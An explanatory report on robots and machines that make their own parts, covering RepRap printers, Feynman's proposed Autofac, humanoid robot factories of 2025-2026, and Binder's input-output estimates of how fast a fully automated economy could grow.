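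Sells (2009) analysed the copy in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* and found that Darwin could print 48% of its own parts by count, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. These fasteners made up 73% of all the parts, and including them lowers the share to 13%.

The share by mass is probably lower still. Jones and colleagues give Darwin's weight as 14 kg and the volume of its printed parts as 1,200 millilitres. If those parts were solid plastic, they would weigh about 1.5 kg, or 11% of the machine. The next model, Mendel, weighed only 7 kg but had almost as much printed plastic, so its share by mass was up to 20%, although its share by count was still 48%.

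A designer can change these ratios without giving the printer any new abilities. Jones and colleagues point out that builders could glue a RepRap together instead of bolting it, which would eliminate most of the fasteners and raise the second figure towards the first. Some Mendel owners replaced the rolling bearings with plain ones, which raised the printed share to 57%. However, gluing the machine makes it harder to repair, and plain bearings make it less robust.

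Sells thought the ratio could rise to 67% with a redesign, and to 94% if the printer gained three more tools, for printing resin, a conductive alloy and flexible plastic. The remaining 6% would include motors, conductive cable, a heating element and some of the electronics, which Sells did not expect a RepRap to make until the far future. The RepRap project later gave a figure of 70% on its website, and said that future versions would make their own circuitry but not their own chips. None of these figures includes assembly work, so a printer at 94% could need as much human help to put together as one at 48%.

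There were four RepRap machines at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that two and a half years later there were about 4,500 machines descended from the design. That is about ten doublings, or one every three months. Darwin could print a full set of parts in under three days of continuous running, so printing speed did not limit growth. Someone had to want a printer, buy the motors and electronics, and spend time building it. Jones and colleagues also couldn't tell how many of the 4,500 had come from other RepRaps, because some makers produced the parts in other ways, including a father and son who cut theirs from wood.

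### Why later printers make fewer of their own parts

The first companies to sell printers based on the RepRap idea, MakerBot in the United States and Bits From Bytes in Britain, gave up much of its closure by using laser-cut parts. Their printers could make all the plastic parts for a RepRap, but not a significant share of their own. A laser can cut a flat panel in minutes, while a plastic printer takes hours to print one, so a company that wants to sell many printers has little reason to print the frame.

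Prusa Research, a Czech company that grew out of the project, still prints many of its printers' parts. Its *About us* page, which mentions events in 2026, describes a farm of about 700 printers that make parts for new printers. In about 2021, the farm had 600 printers running around the clock, tended by human operators. According to the *About us* page, each printer can print a full set of plastic parts for an older model, the MK3S+, in 27 hours. At that rate, 700 printers could make more than 18,000 sets a month, and the company ships just over 10,000 printers a month. As with FANUC's robots, adding printers to the farm would take only a small share of output.

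Prusa acknowledges that injection moulding, which forces molten plastic into a metal mould, might be more efficient in some cases. A mould can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but each part it makes is very cheap. Suppose a mould costs $30,000, a printed part costs $1 and a moulded one costs 10 cents. The mould would pay for itself after about 33,000 parts, or just over three months if every printer the company shipped used one. Prusa prints its parts because it keeps changing its designs. It can send a new file to the farm and ship improved printers within hours, whereas a design change could make a mould useless.

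Prusa prints parts where flexibility matters more than speed, and buys or cuts the rest. Its CORE One printer has a laser-cut steel frame with printed parts inside, according to *Prusa Core One innovating or catching up*. *Prusa introduces CORE One+ as a revised version of CORE One* reports that owners can also print the parts to upgrade that model to its successor. The printer can therefore still make some parts for its own maintenance and improvement, as in the original RepRap idea, although its frame comes from a different kind of machine.

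Prusa has more than 1,200 employees. If each works 160 hours a month, the company uses about 19 hours of staff time for each printer it ships. That figure includes software, customer support and work on other products such as filament, so the direct labour in one printer must be lower. It excludes the labour of making the motors, chips and steel. Printing the plastic parts automates one stage of the process, and most of the total human labour is probably in the other stages.

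### The Autofac

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), Carl Feynman proposed the "Autofac", a machine that would do the assembly as well. The design is a metal shed about a metre on each side that weighs 50 kg. It contains a two-armed, 30-centimetre robot, a lathe, a milling machine, a grinder, a small oven and other metalworking tools, all about a fifth of the normal size. An AI model in a remote data centre would control the robot and ask a person for help when it got stuck. The Autofac would take in a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies, and build a second Autofac next door in about a month.

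Feynman estimated the doubling time from the price of a full-sized machine shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel, treated the rest as labour, and concluded that a machinist would need about a year to build another shop. A professional machinist thought that was about right. Machines a fifth of the size can do the same job five times as fast, if their parts move at the same speed. The Autofac also works around the clock, which speeds it up by another factor of four, but Feynman assumed that the robot would be clumsy and take twice as long as a person. A year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

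Each of those factors is uncertain, and Feynman says the result may be too low if the list omits an important machine. The scaling rule also fails for some equipment. Small motors and ovens take up relatively more space than large ones, and the NASA team similarly found that its chemical plants couldn't shrink much further. Doubling every five weeks would turn one Autofac into about a thousand in a year and a billion in three, which is Feynman's plan for Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic.

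At first the Autofac would have very little closure of materials, since it would buy all its steel. Its descendants would build wind turbines and a steel mill, and after that each copy would need only a "starter pack" of about a kilogram. Feynman estimates that an Autofac's inputs are 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including electronics. A kilogram is 2% of 50 kg, so the pack seems to leave out the 6% that is lubricant and cutting fluid, about 3 kg.

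Even without the lubricant, a billion Autofacs would need a million tonnes of starter packs, half of them in the last five weeks. To keep up, an industry outside the island, with its own workers, would have to double its output of cameras, motor controllers and circuit boards every five weeks. Feynman notes that human help per Autofac would likewise have to fall exponentially as their number grew, and suggests sharing each answer with all of them, but is unsure how to update the AI model while it is running.

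Many of the objections in the essay's comments were about these inputs. One reader thought Feynman had underestimated how much of the effort goes into the starter pack rather than the steelwork. Feynman replied that the proportions came from the American economy as a whole, but conceded much of the point by agreeing that the other parts were far more valuable per kilogram than steel.

Others named things missing from the list of tools. Modern machine shops use carbide cutting tools, which wear out and are a major expense. Feynman proposed going back to hardened steel, which the Autofac could soften, reshape and harden again, but another reader pointed out that this kind of steel also contains uncommon metals. Motors need cores made of thin, insulated sheets of a special steel, and may need permanent magnets. Each copy need not be less accurate than the last, because toolmakers had worked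 out by about 1840 how to make precise tools with less precise ones, and an Autofac could use the same methods.

A reader with experience of automated machining described a company that had tried for more than ten years to run its production without people. Its robotic cells often ran unattended for six hours or more, but some needed frequent attention. The reader argued that the real obstacle was the lack of an AI that could change worn cutting tools and clear tangled metal shavings. That judgement was about the AI of 2024, and better software could solve the problem without changing the Autofac's tools.

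The economic objection doesn't depend on how good the AI is. One reader argued that the whole industrial economy is already an Autofac, and that people use moulded plastic and carbide tools because they are cheaper than the alternatives. A machine that does without them has a shorter parts list but produces less from the same inputs. Feynman answered that the aim of simplifying was to make copying faster, and that some inefficiency was acceptable as long as the machine's products were worth more than its inputs. It is unknown whether an Autofac could meet that condition, because nobody has published the price of a starter pack or the human hours that would go into one.

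## Humanoid robot production lines of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several companies announced or opened factories where, in their words, robots build robots, though nobody has built an Autofac. These factories make humanoids, which are robots with two arms, two hands and usually legs. Their makers argue that a human-shaped machine can move between jobs on different production lines, whereas an ordinary robot arm stays at one station. If humanoids could do every job in a humanoid factory and at its suppliers, the industry could build its own workforce.

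None of these plants is close to that. In the plant with the most detailed public description, humanoids load and carry parts, while ordinary arms, carts and people do most of the other work.

### XPENG's line in Guangzhou

The Chinese carmaker XPENG started a production line for its IRON humanoid in Guangzhou in September 2026. XPENG (2026) announced that it had automated more than 80% of the plant's "core processes", using quality systems from its car factories. According to TechNode, the first IRON went through automated final assembly and then walked off the line.

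XPENG did not define a core process. Humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* notes that the company also didn't identify the assembly or test steps behind the 80% figure, or give any capacity, cycle time, yield or production cost. People presumably do the remaining core processes and an unknown share of everything else, and those steps could be the slow ones. Each of IRON's hands can move in 21 independent ways, and another manufacturer, Agile Robots, still leaves hands, among other parts, to people.

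In the announcement, XPENG states that each IRON robot contains three of its own Turing AI chips, but does not name the chips' manufacturer or the suppliers of the motors, gears and bearings. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate a closure ratio for IRON in any unit.

XPENG doesn't describe the machines on the line either, but there is no sign that they are humanoids. It plans to use the first IRONs for guided tours, shopping assistance and patrols at its sales centres and offices. TechNode reports that the company expects the robot to start with dangerous and repetitive tasks, which could include factory work, but neither account mentions IRONs building more IRONs.

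XPENG also calls the line the world's first of its kind, which is doubtful. Five months earlier, China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026) described a factory in Foshan, co-built by the robot maker Leju, as having China's first automated production line for humanoids, able to make more than 10,000 a year.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

UBTECH, a humanoid maker based in Shenzhen, opened a plant in the southern Chinese city of Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. The plant can produce 10,000 humanoids a year, or one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). The table is based on two fuller accounts of the process, Cao's *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (2026) and Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026).

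| Step | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unstacking, stacking, loading and carrying | UBTECH's Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 humanoids | Operators work with the humanoids |
| Transport between areas | Driverless carts and forklifts | None described |
| Final assembly | Collaborative arms, power-assisted manipulators, carts and rotating workbenches | Not specified, but probably present |
| Testing | A test of more than four hours, and a lighting tunnel for checking the exterior | None described |
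| Storage | An automated warehouse for 112 robots | None described |

The equipment suggests that people do much of the final assembly. Collaborative arms are designed to work safely next to people, and a power-assisted manipulator usually takes the weight of a part while a worker guides it into place. UBTECH's humanoids do jobs that driverless carts and simple arms already do in other factories. The company has not published the share of steps it has automated or the number of workers.

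The capacity figure is also consistent with a plant that runs only during its workers' shifts. At six robots an hour, making 10,000 takes 1,667 hours, or one eight-hour shift on 208 days of the year. At the same rate, a plant that ran around the clock without people could make more than 50,000 a year, although UBTECH may not expect to sell that many.

Ten minutes is the time between finished robots, not the time it takes to build one. At full speed, at least 24 robots would be in the four-hour test at any moment.

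Cao describes a chain that runs from subassembly to final assembly, testing and storage. It includes no casting, machining or motor winding, so the parts presumably come from suppliers or other UBTECH sites. FANUC's robot factories are more self-sufficient because a plant next door machines many of their parts.

### Agile Robots, Figure and Tesla

Agile Robots, which grew out of German aerospace research, makes robot arms and a humanoid called Agile ONE in Munich. Robots there assemble other robots, but people still assemble the hands and do the final assembly, according to *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026). The company also uses suppliers in China. Unlike the other companies, it sells whole factory systems, and it has installed more than 20,000 automation systems worldwide, so its products already help make other goods. It aims to ship thousands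 of units in 2026, but it is unclear how many will be humanoids.

The American company Figure made the most explicit promise to use its own product. In March 2025, Figure's *BotQ*, which introduced the factory of that name, stated that humanoids would help build other humanoids there within the year, assembling key components and carrying materials between stations under human supervision. The automation that Figure said it had already chosen was more conventional: a machine that greases gearboxes and a robot that picks up, scans and tests battery cells.

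In its April 2026 progress report on BotQ, Figure described more than 150 workstations with production software but did not mention humanoids working at them. It listed the finished robots' uses as internal research, data collection, housework and the development of commercial uses. Some may also have worked on the line, but Figure had prominently promised that they would, so it would probably have mentioned it.

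Figure assembles its own actuators (the motor and gearbox units that move the joints), hands and batteries, but buys many of the individual parts from hundreds of suppliers around the world. It used to machine many parts from solid metal, and some took more than a week to machine. It now moulds, casts or stamps them, some in under 20 seconds, but this shifts some of the labour to toolmakers, who first have to make complex steel moulds.

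Tesla, which has the largest plans, stopped making two car models at its factory in Fremont, California, and converted the line to its Optimus humanoid. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Tesla moved workers and engineers from those cars, and dozens more from another model, to the robot programme. The report describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line, and suppliers that couldn't maintain quality at higher volumes. Managers were aiming for a continuous automated line by the end of 2026.

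Most of the Optimus robots stay inside Tesla for testing, training and data collection. Those that work in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in supervised areas, and it is unclear whether any of those tasks involve building Optimus. The later stages also face a supply problem. Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, reports that Tesla has had to redesign many components because nobody sells suitable ones ready-made. For now, Tesla has to expand a new supply chain as well as a factory to increase production.

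### Capacity and deliveries

Companies usually announce how many robots a plant could make, which can be far more than it does make.

| Plant | Stated capacity per year | Output or sales |
|---|---|---|
| XPENG, Guangzhou | Not disclosed | First robot completed in September 2026 |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou | 10,000 | Company sold 921 full-size humanoids in January–June 2026, before the plant opened |
| Figure, BotQ | 12,000 | 1,000th Figure 03 by July 2026 |
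| Tesla, Fremont | 1 million (design) | Several hundred a week in August 2026 |
| Tesla, Texas | 10 million (planned) | Under construction in September 2026 |

In the first half of 2026, UBTECH sold full-size humanoids at a rate of about 1,840 a year, or 18% of the new Liuzhou plant's annual capacity. Gasgoo also reports total humanoid sales of 16,123 for the same six months, so 94% of the units were smaller models. That total exceeds the plant's annual capacity, but the two figures are not comparable because the plant mainly makes industrial humanoids.

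UBTECH's targets have moved in both directions. China Daily (2025) reported in May 2025 that UBTECH aimed to produce about 1,000 humanoids that year. In January 2026, the company said it had met a target of delivering 500 factory humanoids and aimed to produce 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). In November 2025, UBTECH had planned to reach a capacity of 10,000 only in 2027, so it completed the plant early.

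Figure's production numbers are not quite consistent. In April 2026 it said that it had gone from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days, and that its production targets required that rate. One robot an hour around the clock is 8,760 a year, well short of 12,000 unless BotQ can run more than one line at that rate. Actual output was lower still. Figure had delivered just over 350 of its current model by late April, and AlgeriaTech reports that it announced the 1,000th on 23 July. That is about 650 in twelve weeks, or between seven and eight a day.

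If "several hundred" a week means 400, Tesla's output in August would come to about 20,000 robots a year, or 2% of the Fremont line's design capacity. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported that Elon Musk said in October that Tesla had installed the "vast majority" of that line and would probably need "a year, maybe longer" to reach the full rate. The company's written update called the work an "Early Ramp" and, as EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) noted, gave no output target. By early December, Musk expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, adds that Musk gave no number of robots and that Tesla's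 report has a dash in place of a capacity figure for Optimus.

Manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, shipped more than 5,000 each, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer. UBTECH's and Figure's stated capacities together already exceed the worldwide total. Chan cites experts who believe that demand for humanoids lags behind the capacity to build them. The same was usually true of FANUC's robot arms.

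Many customers don't use humanoids to produce anything. Corporate and academic laboratories buy them for research, and many of China's 2025 orders came from state-owned enterprises, which wanted them for sites such as power plants and data centres or for entertainment. The manufacturers hope that robots in use will generate data for training better AI models, which would make the next robots more useful. That feedback loop may matter a great deal, but it differs from robots making robots because it can run while people do all the assembly.

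### How fast humanoids work

The published speed comparisons come mainly from UBTECH. In July 2024 its small Walker S Lite spent 21 days moving materials at a Geely car factory. According to China Daily, it moved slowly, relied on QR codes to navigate, and reached 20% of a human worker's efficiency. In January 2026 UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said the newer Walker S2 was 30 to 50% as efficient as a human worker, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. The company hoped to reach 80% by 2027.

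These figures are weak evidence of fast progress because they cover different robots and probably different tasks, and UBTECH has not published how it measured them. The Walker models of January 2026 also needed a person to change their hands between tasks. The claim of "at most half" is credible mainly because a company has little reason to understate its own product. *UBTech*, by the research institute MERICS, takes this claim as evidence that humanoids are still in early prototyping, and notes that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have been limited to pilots and concept tests.

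BMW has tested Figure's robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they move components from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports that BMW's logistics chief there told the New York Times in August 2026 that the robots were improving quickly but were "still slower than humans". A customer's account is useful because the manufacturer's can differ considerably. Fortune (2025) reported that Figure's chief executive had publicised "end-to-end operations" at BMW, while a BMW spokesperson described a single robot doing one limited chore. Figure did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

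A slow robot can still replace a worker if it works longer hours. A humanoid that runs for 140 hours a week at 40% of human speed does as much as a person does in 56 hours, which is more than most people work in a week. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets told the Financial Times, in a report carried by the Irish Times, that 80% of human efficiency might be enough because robots don't need breaks or holidays.

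Cost weakens the case. UBTECH's revenue from full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 averaged about 640,000 yuan ($95,000) per robot. Such a robot, working at 40% of the speed of a $30-an-hour worker, would save $12 an hour. If it ran around the clock, it would pay for itself in about 47 weeks, not counting power, repairs and supervision. Binder's cheaper, hypothetical robot would take six weeks. UBTECH's would still be a good investment for a factory if it could do the whole job, which current humanoids generally can't.

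Supervision matters even more for labour closure than robot speed, which determines how many robots a factory needs, because the human work that remains depends on how many robots one person can supervise. In an invented example, a task takes a person eight hours and a humanoid 20. If one person has to watch every two robots, the task takes ten hours of supervision, two more than if a person did it. If one person can watch ten robots, supervision falls to two hours.

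Some of these jobs may not need a humanoid. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, argues that simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Humanoids would have an advantage in jobs that are too varied or too rare to justify a specialized machine.

### What automating 80% of assembly would save

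The 80% figure does not measure the total human labour in a robot, so it does not mean that XPENG's robots are four-fifths of the way to making themselves. An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a humanoid takes 1,000 hours of human labour across the whole supply chain, including 100 hours of final assembly. Automating 80% of the assembly work would remove 80 hours, or 8% of the total, so the same number of workers could make about 9% more robots. Automating all of the assembly would save only 10% of the labour.

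The result depends on the final plant's share of the labour. The 10% share is similar to the Economic Policy Institute's estimate for car manufacturing, but the figure for metalworking machinery is 48%. If the humanoid maker's own plant accounted for 480 of the 1,000 hours, automating 80% of that work would remove 384 hours, or 38% of the total.

The example is also generous to the company, because automating 80% of the *processes* in final assembly may remove less than 80% of the *hours*. Suppose final assembly has ten core processes, and the company automates eight quick ones that took 40 hours in all. The other two, fitting the hands and routing the cables, take 60 hours. The company could truthfully report that it had automated 80% of its core processes after removing only 40 hours, or 4% of the example's total hours.

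Automation also adds labour. Suppose engineers and equipment makers spend 200,000 hours designing, building and maintaining the automated line. If the line makes 10,000 robots before a redesign makes it obsolete, that work adds 20 hours per robot, and the saving falls from 80 hours to 60. If the line makes only 1,000, the work adds 200 hours per robot, and each robot takes more human labour than one built by hand. Low output and frequent redesigns are both realistic for humanoids in 2026. For example, the Optimus version that Tesla was building in September was not the one it planned to sell.

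Other percentages can be misleading in the same way. China Daily's report on Leju gives a "localization rate" of more than 95% for its flagship humanoid. This is presumably the share of the robot that comes from Chinese suppliers, though the report doesn't specify whether it is measured by value or by number of parts. The rate is a kind of closure ratio for China, but it doesn't measure automation, since people could have made all of those parts by hand.

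### Disclosures that would make closure measurable

Manufacturers could turn these claims into a measure of closure by publishing the following:

- **Human hours per finished robot.** The count should cover everyone at the plant, including those who inspect, repair, program and maintain, and the company should give it for the periods before and after automation.
- **The time people spend on each step.** Leju has reported 24 assembly processes, 77 inspections and 41 tests, but the number of steps is of little use without the human time in each.
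- **Robots completed, and the share that pass first time.** Figure reported in April 2026 that more than 80% of its robots passed the final tests at the first attempt. Up to a fifth therefore needed further work, presumably by people.
- **Bought-in parts by value and mass, with the labour in them.** Few suppliers know the total labour in what they sell, but a breakdown of spending by type of part would allow an estimate.
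- **The labour in the production equipment.** This includes moulds and software, and a company would also need to state how many robots it expects to make before replacing them.
- **The work of any humanoids on the line.** The useful figures are how many there are, which tasks they do, how many hours they run and how often a person has to step in.
- **The destination of finished robots.** A humanoid that greets shoppers adds nothing to the capacity to make machines, while one that loads a machine tool may do so.

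The first three would be enough to calculate direct human labour, and a company could collect them from its own records. Supplier labour is harder to calculate because Figure alone has hundreds of suppliers, each with suppliers of its own. Any estimate would need industry-wide statistics to fill the gaps.

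## The US economy as a self-reproducing system: Binder's input–output calculation

Input–output tables record what every industry buys from every other, so they cover the suppliers that a robot maker can't trace. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) combines the US tables with data on factories and equipment to calculate how fast an economy could copy itself if machines did all the work, and what would then limit its growth. People have supplied some of the work in every real case so far, from FANUC's plants to the RepRap. The calculation applies to an economy that has already reached labour closure, and doesn't measure how close today's economy is to that point.

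### Growth with one product

In an invented example, an economy makes one all-purpose product that serves as material, machine and building. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.45 units as inputs and requires a capital stock of 0.8 units, a tenth of which wears out each year. Replacing that tenth takes another 0.08 units. That leaves 1 − 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.47 units to invest, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.47 / 0.8 = 0.59 a year. If new capital starts producing at once, output doubles in ln 2 / 0.59, or about 1.2 years.

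This calculation does not include the number of workers. Growth depends on how much output the economy can invest and how much capital it needs to produce more. The need for capital has a particularly strong effect. If the same output required only 0.4 units of capital, growth would rise to 1.28 a year and output would double in about six and a half months.

### Growth with many products

A real economy can't use spare steel as a computer, so Binder keeps a separate balance for each product:

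*x* = (*A* + *D* + *gB*)*x*

- *x* lists how much each sector produces in a year, in dollars.
- *A* gives the inputs that production uses up, such as the dollars' worth of steel in each dollar's worth of cars.
- *D* gives the goods needed each year to replace worn-out equipment and buildings, per dollar of each sector's output.
- *B* gives the stock of equipment and buildings that each sector needs per dollar of yearly output.
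- *g* is the growth rate. A sector that grows at rate *g* has to add *g* times its existing stock each year.

The left side is what the economy produces, and the right side is what it needs for every sector to grow at the same rate. There are no terms for consumption or exports because Binder first assumes that the economy reinvests everything and doesn't trade.

An economy with two products shows how the growth rate depends on the mix of products. Suppose that making $1 of machines takes 10 cents of machines (as parts and replacements) and 40 cents of materials, and requires a stock of 50 cents of machines. Making $1 of materials takes 10 cents of machines and 20 cents of materials, and requires a stock of $1 of machines. If the economy makes $100 of each in a year, it uses $20 of the machines and can add the other $80 to a stock of $150, for a growth rate of 0.53. But it also has $40 of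 materials left over that it can't use. If it makes only $50 of materials, no materials are left over. It then uses $15 of machines and adds $85 to a stock of $100, for a growth rate of 0.85. If it made any less, the machine builders would run short of materials, so 0.85 is the maximum.

Binder needs a more general method to find the best mix of 398 products. For any growth rate *g*, the matrix *A* + *D* + *gB* converts a list of outputs into a list of what the economy needs to produce them and grow at that rate. An eigenvector is a mix that the matrix scales up or down without changing its proportions, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a matrix has no negative entries and each product depends at least indirectly on every other, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue has a mix with a positive amount of every product.

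If the largest eigenvalue is below 1, the economy makes more of everything than it needs and could grow faster. If it is above 1, no mix of outputs can meet all the needs. Faster growth increases the needs, so the maximum growth rate is where the largest eigenvalue reaches 1. In the two-product economy, the largest eigenvalue is 0.77 at a growth rate of 0.5 and 1 at a growth rate of 0.85. Binder solves an equivalent form of the equation in which the growth rate is the eigenvalue.

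### Leontief, von Neumann and Sraffa

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could mobilise for another war.

The growth calculation comes from John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying automaton. In a 1937 paper, published in English in 1945, he showed that an economy whose products are made from one another has a maximum rate of balanced growth. He assumed that the supply of labour could expand without limit, and he counted the goods workers consume as inputs to production. In effect, the economy could get more workers by supplying more food. That assumption is unrealistic for people when output doubles every year, but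 it would be reasonable for robots.

Vienneau (2014), in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air*, had already connected the theory with robots, observing that an economy with zero wages can describe a future in which robots make robots, and that its maximum rate of profit is finite and equals von Neumann's maximum growth rate. Growth would be limited even with free labour, because machines would still take time to produce other machines.

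The Italian economist Piero Sraffa worked out which products affect that maximum. In *Production of Commodities by Means of Commodities* (1960), he called a product "basic" if it is needed, directly or indirectly, to make every product. Steel is basic because even a shirt needs a loom, a loom needs a lathe and a lathe needs steel. If no producer needs shirts, a more efficient way to make them leaves the maximum growth rate unchanged, while a way to make steel with less equipment raises it. The shoe and machine-tool factories discussed earlier differ in the same way.

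Automation can change which products are basic. If the economy must supply steelworkers with shirts, shirts are an input to steel and therefore to everything else. If robots replace the steelworkers, shirts stop being basic, and robots and computer chips become basic instead.

Real tables don't separate the two groups cleanly. In Binder's example, a mining company buys lunch for its staff, and the tables record the lunch as an input to ore. Catering therefore counts as a basic industry even in a calculation that assumes there are no miners. Part 1 of the series leaves such purchases in, and Part 3 removes them.

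### The data and the price of a robot workforce

The most recent detailed tables, for 2017, cover 402 industries. Binder uses the 398 products for which the tables also list a matching industry. The Bureau of Economic Analysis reports capital (equipment and buildings) for only about 70 broader industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 sectors the same capital per dollar of output as its parent industry. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%. Binder also adds the roads, water systems and public power utilities that private firms rely on, which raises the total capital stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

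With free labour, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, so output doubles in about 14 months. Binder then adds the cost of the machines that would replace the workers. A $30,000 robot that works almost around the clock replaces about four full-time workers, who earn about $70,000 a year each. A data-centre server that costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, replaces about 130 workers. Replacing each dollar of yearly pay for physical work therefore requires about 10 cents' worth of robots and 5 cents' worth of data centre. These costs lower the growth rate only to 0.56.

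The results also depend on how many hours factories run. Many plants run one shift a day, and robots could use the same equipment at night. The table gives Binder's annual growth rates, with doubling times in months.

| How plants operate | Free labour | With robot and computing costs | With ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14) | 0.56 (15) | 0.33 (25) |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 (11) | 0.72 (12) | 0.42 (20) |
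| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (10) | 0.79 (11) | 0.46 (18) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (6) | 1.26 (7) | 0.69 (12) |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows, since machines still need to cool and cutting tools still wear out. These figures assume equipment wears out with age. If it wore out with use instead, growth would be about 0.03 lower in the third row and 0.09 lower in the fourth.

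In the shorter article for general readers, Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the growth rate significantly. This claim is hard to reconcile with the first row, where the same increase reduces the growth rate by about two-fifths and adds ten months to the doubling time.

The higher cost is also plausible. A $95,000 UBTECH humanoid working at 40% of human speed costs about eight times as much per unit of work as Binder's robot, though mass production could lower the price considerably. For computing, Binder relies on Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain. Its plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so the requirement could be more than ten times the central estimate.

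### Construction lags, depletion and consumption

New capital takes time to install, and the delay lowers the growth rate considerably in an economy that grows this fast. In the one-product example, suppose that goods set aside for expansion come into use half a year later. The goods coming into use today were set aside six months ago, when the economy was smaller, so the growth rate has to satisfy *g* = 0.59 × e^(−0.5*g*), which gives about 0.47. A two-year delay would reduce it to about 0.31.

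The relevant delay is shorter than the construction time because builders add materials throughout construction. If a factory takes six months to build, the average delay between installing a piece of it and opening the factory is about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. With plants running around the clock, a six-month delay for structures reduces Binder's growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68, and a two-year delay reduces it to 0.49.

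Mining becomes harder as companies exhaust the best deposits. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again. Binder estimates that the ore would then contain about 0.37% copper instead of 0.5%, and that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. But even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

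Oil and gas are a more serious constraint. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and building a second capital stock of today's size would use up much of the rest. If oil and gas wells needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall to 0.58. Replacing fossil fuels altogether would slow it further, to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs. A reader objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed, so 0.45 is probably too high.

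People would also consume some of the output. Binder uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. The table adds each of these effects in turn.

| Effect added | Plants operate as now | Plants operate around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Twice as much equipment for mines and wells | 0.51 | 0.70 |
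| Waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The claim that a fully automated economy could double in about a year depends on running plants around the clock and reinvesting nearly all output. If plants operate as they do now and people consume as the model predicts, doubling takes about three years, which is still far faster than the few decades it takes at present.

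The third row is also optimistic. Binder intends it to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. With plants running around the clock, it lowers growth by only 0.09 a year, while the separate estimates for nuclear and solar power imply a loss of about 0.3. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore grow more slowly than the rates in the lower rows, at least with the technology of the next few years.

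### What the fastest-growing economy makes

The calculation also gives the mix of products in the fastest-growing economy, which is very different from today's mix. The table shows the main sectors as shares of total output, with robot and computing costs included.

| Sector | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
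| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

Machinery's share rises sixteenfold and that of primary metals elevenfold. Binder warns against taking the shares too literally, because they use current prices, which would change a great deal during the transition. An actual economy would also need time to change its mix of industries. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double for the first time.

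Robot manufacturing is a small part of the total, so automating the assembly of robots closes little of the loop. If human work is spread across sectors roughly in proportion to their output, fully automating every robot factory would remove 1.4% of the work. The same workforce could then support about 1.4% more output, which an economy that doubles every year adds in about a week. Automating final assembly, which XPENG and UBTECH have partly done, would save even less because it is only one stage of robot manufacturing.

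Human work is not spread so evenly in practice. At the Economic Policy Institute's rates of direct employment, $100 million of output in the fastest-growing mix would need about 106 people in construction, 75 in machinery, and between one and six in robot manufacturing, depending on whether a robot plant is more like a car plant or a machine builder. Robots would affect growth mainly by working on building sites and in machine shops, rather than by automating their own production.

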